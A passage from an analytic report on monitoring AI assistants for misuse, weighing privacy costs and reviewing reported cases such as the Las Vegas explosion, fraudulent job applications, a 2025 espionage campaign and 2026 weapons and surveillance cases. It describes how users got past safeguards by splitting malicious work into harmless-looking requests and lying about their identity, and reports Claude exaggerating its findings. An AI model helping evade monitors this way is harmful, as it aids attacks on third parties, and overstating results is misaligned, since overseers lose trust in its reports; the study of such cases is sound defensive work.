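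A developer could instead charge for new accounts. Suppose each account costs 20 and the employee needs 15, one for each of five attempts at three questions. She pays 300, which is little compared with the 2 million she hopes to make from land, but a fee of 20 may turn away a student who wants one answer. Charges work better against people who need thousands of attempts than against someone with a few valuable questions.

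Scoped permission limits each account to the information its owner needs. The retailer could let drivers ask about rail links and dock staff ask about ports, so that no employee could ask all three questions alone. An employer can do this because it knows what its employees do, but the operator of a public assistant knows this only about the few users it has vetted. Two employees with different permissions could still share their answers.

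Control over use keeps the answer inside a system that the developer runs. For a programming task, an assistant might run a piece of code in an isolated environment and return only the result, so the user couldn't take the code away and combine it with other pieces. A trusted record of what the code did would also give the monitor new evidence, because the record could differ between the two worlds even though the requests don't. This would inconvenience ordinary programmers, who usually want to keep and change their code. The method doesn't work for a plain fact, because once the employee has read that the warehouse needs a port, the retailer can't control what she does with the information.

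### What monitoring costs ordinary users

Every monitor in this section except those that read single conversations requires the developer to keep requests after a conversation ends. Liao and colleagues write that a real system would have to solve problems of privacy, consent, retention, access and auditing. People ask assistants about their health, debts and marriages, and records kept to find patterns across months of questions could be searched for many other purposes.

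A developer deciding how long to keep these records has to trade detection against privacy. If the retailer deletes them after 30 days, it will never have two questions on file from an employee who asks one every six weeks. If it keeps them for five years, it can connect questions asked far apart, but a single theft of the data exposes five years of everyone's conversations. Most of the conversations a human reviewer reads after a flag will also belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

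Another drawback of comparing accounts is that the monitor can refuse one person because of what strangers have asked. Suppose it refuses a trainee's question about floods because the question is the third in a suspicious cluster. An hour earlier, another trainee asked the same question in the same words and got an answer. The developer can't fully explain the difference without revealing other people's requests, so the trainee has no way to show that the monitor made a mistake.

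Each company's records also cover only its own service. The employee could ask one company's assistant about ports and another's about railways, and each company would see only one ordinary question under her verified name. Companies could pool their records to find such cases, but each would then have access to what people had told the others.

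## Reported cases of misuse in deployed systems

The campaigns in those monitoring studies were simulated. Evidence of real misuse comes mostly from companies' descriptions of what banned users had been doing, and in one case from the police. In most of these cases, people had an assistant do parts of a job, so the cases are better evidence about decomposition in general than about prerequisite questions.

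### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (*Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan*, Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025).

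Brown and colleagues open their 2025 study with this case as an example of someone who got help without directly asking how to build a bomb. The question about fireworks fits that description, since anyone planning a party might ask it. But police also released slides of his questions, and some were directly about explosives and how to set them off, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. An outcome-keyed rule could have covered those direct questions.

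OpenAI said that ChatGPT had replied with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned the user against harmful or illegal activities. The AI Incident Database also describes the information as reportedly general and available elsewhere. TechSpot, by contrast, called ChatGPT instrumental in the explosion's success. Police found that he had asked the questions over about an hour in the days before the blast, but their findings don't establish that he needed the answers. He had served in the special forces and deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he may have known some of them already. ChatGPT may still have saved him time, even if every fact was public.

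Police learned of the questions by reviewing his ChatGPT searches after his death, so the case is not evidence that a monitor can catch such a person in time.

### Fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes users who seemed to be trying to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. They had ChatGPT write résumés, cover letters, references from invented colleagues and answers to interview questions. Some apparently got jobs, then asked for help with the work and for excuses to avoid video calls. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts. It said the activity resembled publicly reported schemes linked to North Korea, but it couldn't determine where the users were.

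In June 2025, OpenAI published a second case study, also titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme*. By then similar users were trying to produce tailored résumés automatically, and OpenAI thought contractors were filling in some of the applications.

Many of these requests were ordinary, since honest applicants also ask for cover letters. Others, such as asking how to make an employer's laptop appear to be in another country, gave the developer a reason to look more closely.

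The users also received finished work, whereas the warehouse employee received only facts. An applicant can send a good cover letter without learning to write one, so the lack of skill that held back novices in the laboratory trial protects employers less.

OpenAI said it had seen only a small portion of the activity and couldn't independently assess whether the schemes succeeded. People can invent a work history without ChatGPT, so even if a hiring were confirmed, it would be unclear how much the model had contributed. Automation may have helped most by letting the same people send more applications.

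Neither case study explains what first drew OpenAI's attention. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it focuses on patterns of behaviour so that it can stop threats without disrupting everyday users. Brown and colleagues argue that a developer has to connect many requests to recognise a scheme like this one. That is plausible for the cover letters, but a single request for a cover story might have been enough to start an investigation. OpenAI also observed that the users had exposed themselves by using its models at every step. Someone who used ChatGPT for only a few of the steps would have revealed much less.

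### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators' software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also lied about who they were to get past Claude's training.

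The requests were for actions on other people's networks. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. That would save a lot of labour, but we can't infer from it how many of the intrusions a human team would have managed without Claude. The operators relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

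Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the software made several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the campaign with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The campaign used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium-risk, but they gave it the highest possible risk score because of how the operators had Claude link the steps together.

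Outside experts criticised Anthropic's evidence. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that existing tools could already do what the report described and that outsiders had little means of checking it. He and others mainly complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that attackers leave in a system. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can look for signs of the same attack. A consultant quoted by The Stack described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Several experts in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and one called the announcement a marketing stunt.

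Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with outside firms. Private sharing could help those firms protect their customers, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word for the attribution, the 80 to 90 percent estimate and the division of tasks. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of techniques, has added an entry on the campaign, but it follows Anthropic's account closely, so it isn't much of an independent check.

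### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time, the company published indicators for several cases.

One case allows a rough comparison of direct and divided requests. Someone in Iran used Claude to develop software for spying on people there. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in their exam. According to Anthropic, the user built and tested tools with Claude but didn't use it to run live operations, so we don't know what harm followed. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the smaller requests or explain how it found the accounts.

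A group in Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed its full purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Its members already had relevant expertise and hardware, and they used Claude in place of software engineers they would otherwise have needed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ended up with a working weapon. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By the time it banned their accounts, they had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

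In a third case, a purchasing manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, apparently to obtain restricted goods for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says such cases are hard to detect because each request seems mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described evading European trade controls, so a monitor that read his whole history would have found his purpose. Anthropic doesn't establish whether he obtained anything he couldn't have bought without Claude.

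Sometimes a use is harmful because of facts outside the conversations. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people but used Claude to play thousands of invented ones. In two weeks, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing service and that no single exchange revealed the deception.

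Anthropic also described five cases in biology, involving working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons. It stated that it was not claiming they intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* nevertheless said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

These scientists asked detailed professional questions, and the help they got varied. A researcher studying bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that this help had been mainly clerical. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier left two projects on venoms and toxins largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons.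 The company was often worried by information from outside the questions, such as a link to a military institute or an attempt to hide the user's location. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic runs a programme for vetted users, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the independent tests of classifiers support it.

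### Why no rate of misuse follows

Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues studied a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, but this set is also selective, because they chose accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to classify. The share of these accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

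Suppose the retailer publishes three cases of employees who worked out a secret site from general answers, and 10,000 employees asked similar questions. If it detects half of all such cases and publishes every one it detects, there were about six cases, or 0.06 percent of those who asked. If it detects one in 20 and publishes one in five of those, there were about 300, or 3 percent. The three published cases are consistent with either figure, and nobody could calculate a percentage without knowing how many employees asked harmlessly.

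Developers rarely publish that number. Anthropic comes closest with a review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The review found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and apparently harmless, even though Anthropic had singled out this group for suspicion. But people at those institutions aren't representative of the general public, and the review couldn't include users whose affiliation Anthropic had failed to detect.

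Unreported cases probably differ from the published ones. Anthropic observes that people who state a malicious purpose are often less sophisticated, because capable users know how to make their work look beneficial. Companies can also notice thousands of requests, or a briefing about evading export controls, more easily than a few ordinary questions from an ordinary account.

Developers may also lose the ability to observe some misuse. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called such reports a "brief window" because he expected malicious users to be running their own models within a year. More than a year later, Anthropic could still describe many cases. But a user in Mali had used Claude to help build a surveillance system that ran on local models, and banning his account did not stop it.

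### How the cases compare with the experiments

Researchers use these cases to motivate experiments that test something different. Brown and colleagues cite the Las Vegas explosion and the job applications, but their multiple-choice biology exam can't measure whether partial answers help someone keep a job under a false name.

The experiment on monitoring across accounts is closer to the espionage campaign that inspired it, since both used a coordinator to divide the work among agents. Brown and colleagues report that the experiment's coordinating model solved none of the difficult security tasks alone, but solved 37 to 40 percent when it directed stronger agents. However, the coordinator had a tool that showed whether it had solved each task, while the spies had to find out for themselves which of Claude's claims were false.

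None of these cases closely resembles the warehouse example, in which someone deduces a withheld fact entirely from general answers. Livelsberger's questions about ammunition and fireworks come closest, but he also asked direct questions. Such deductions may be rare outside the laboratory, or companies may not notice them.
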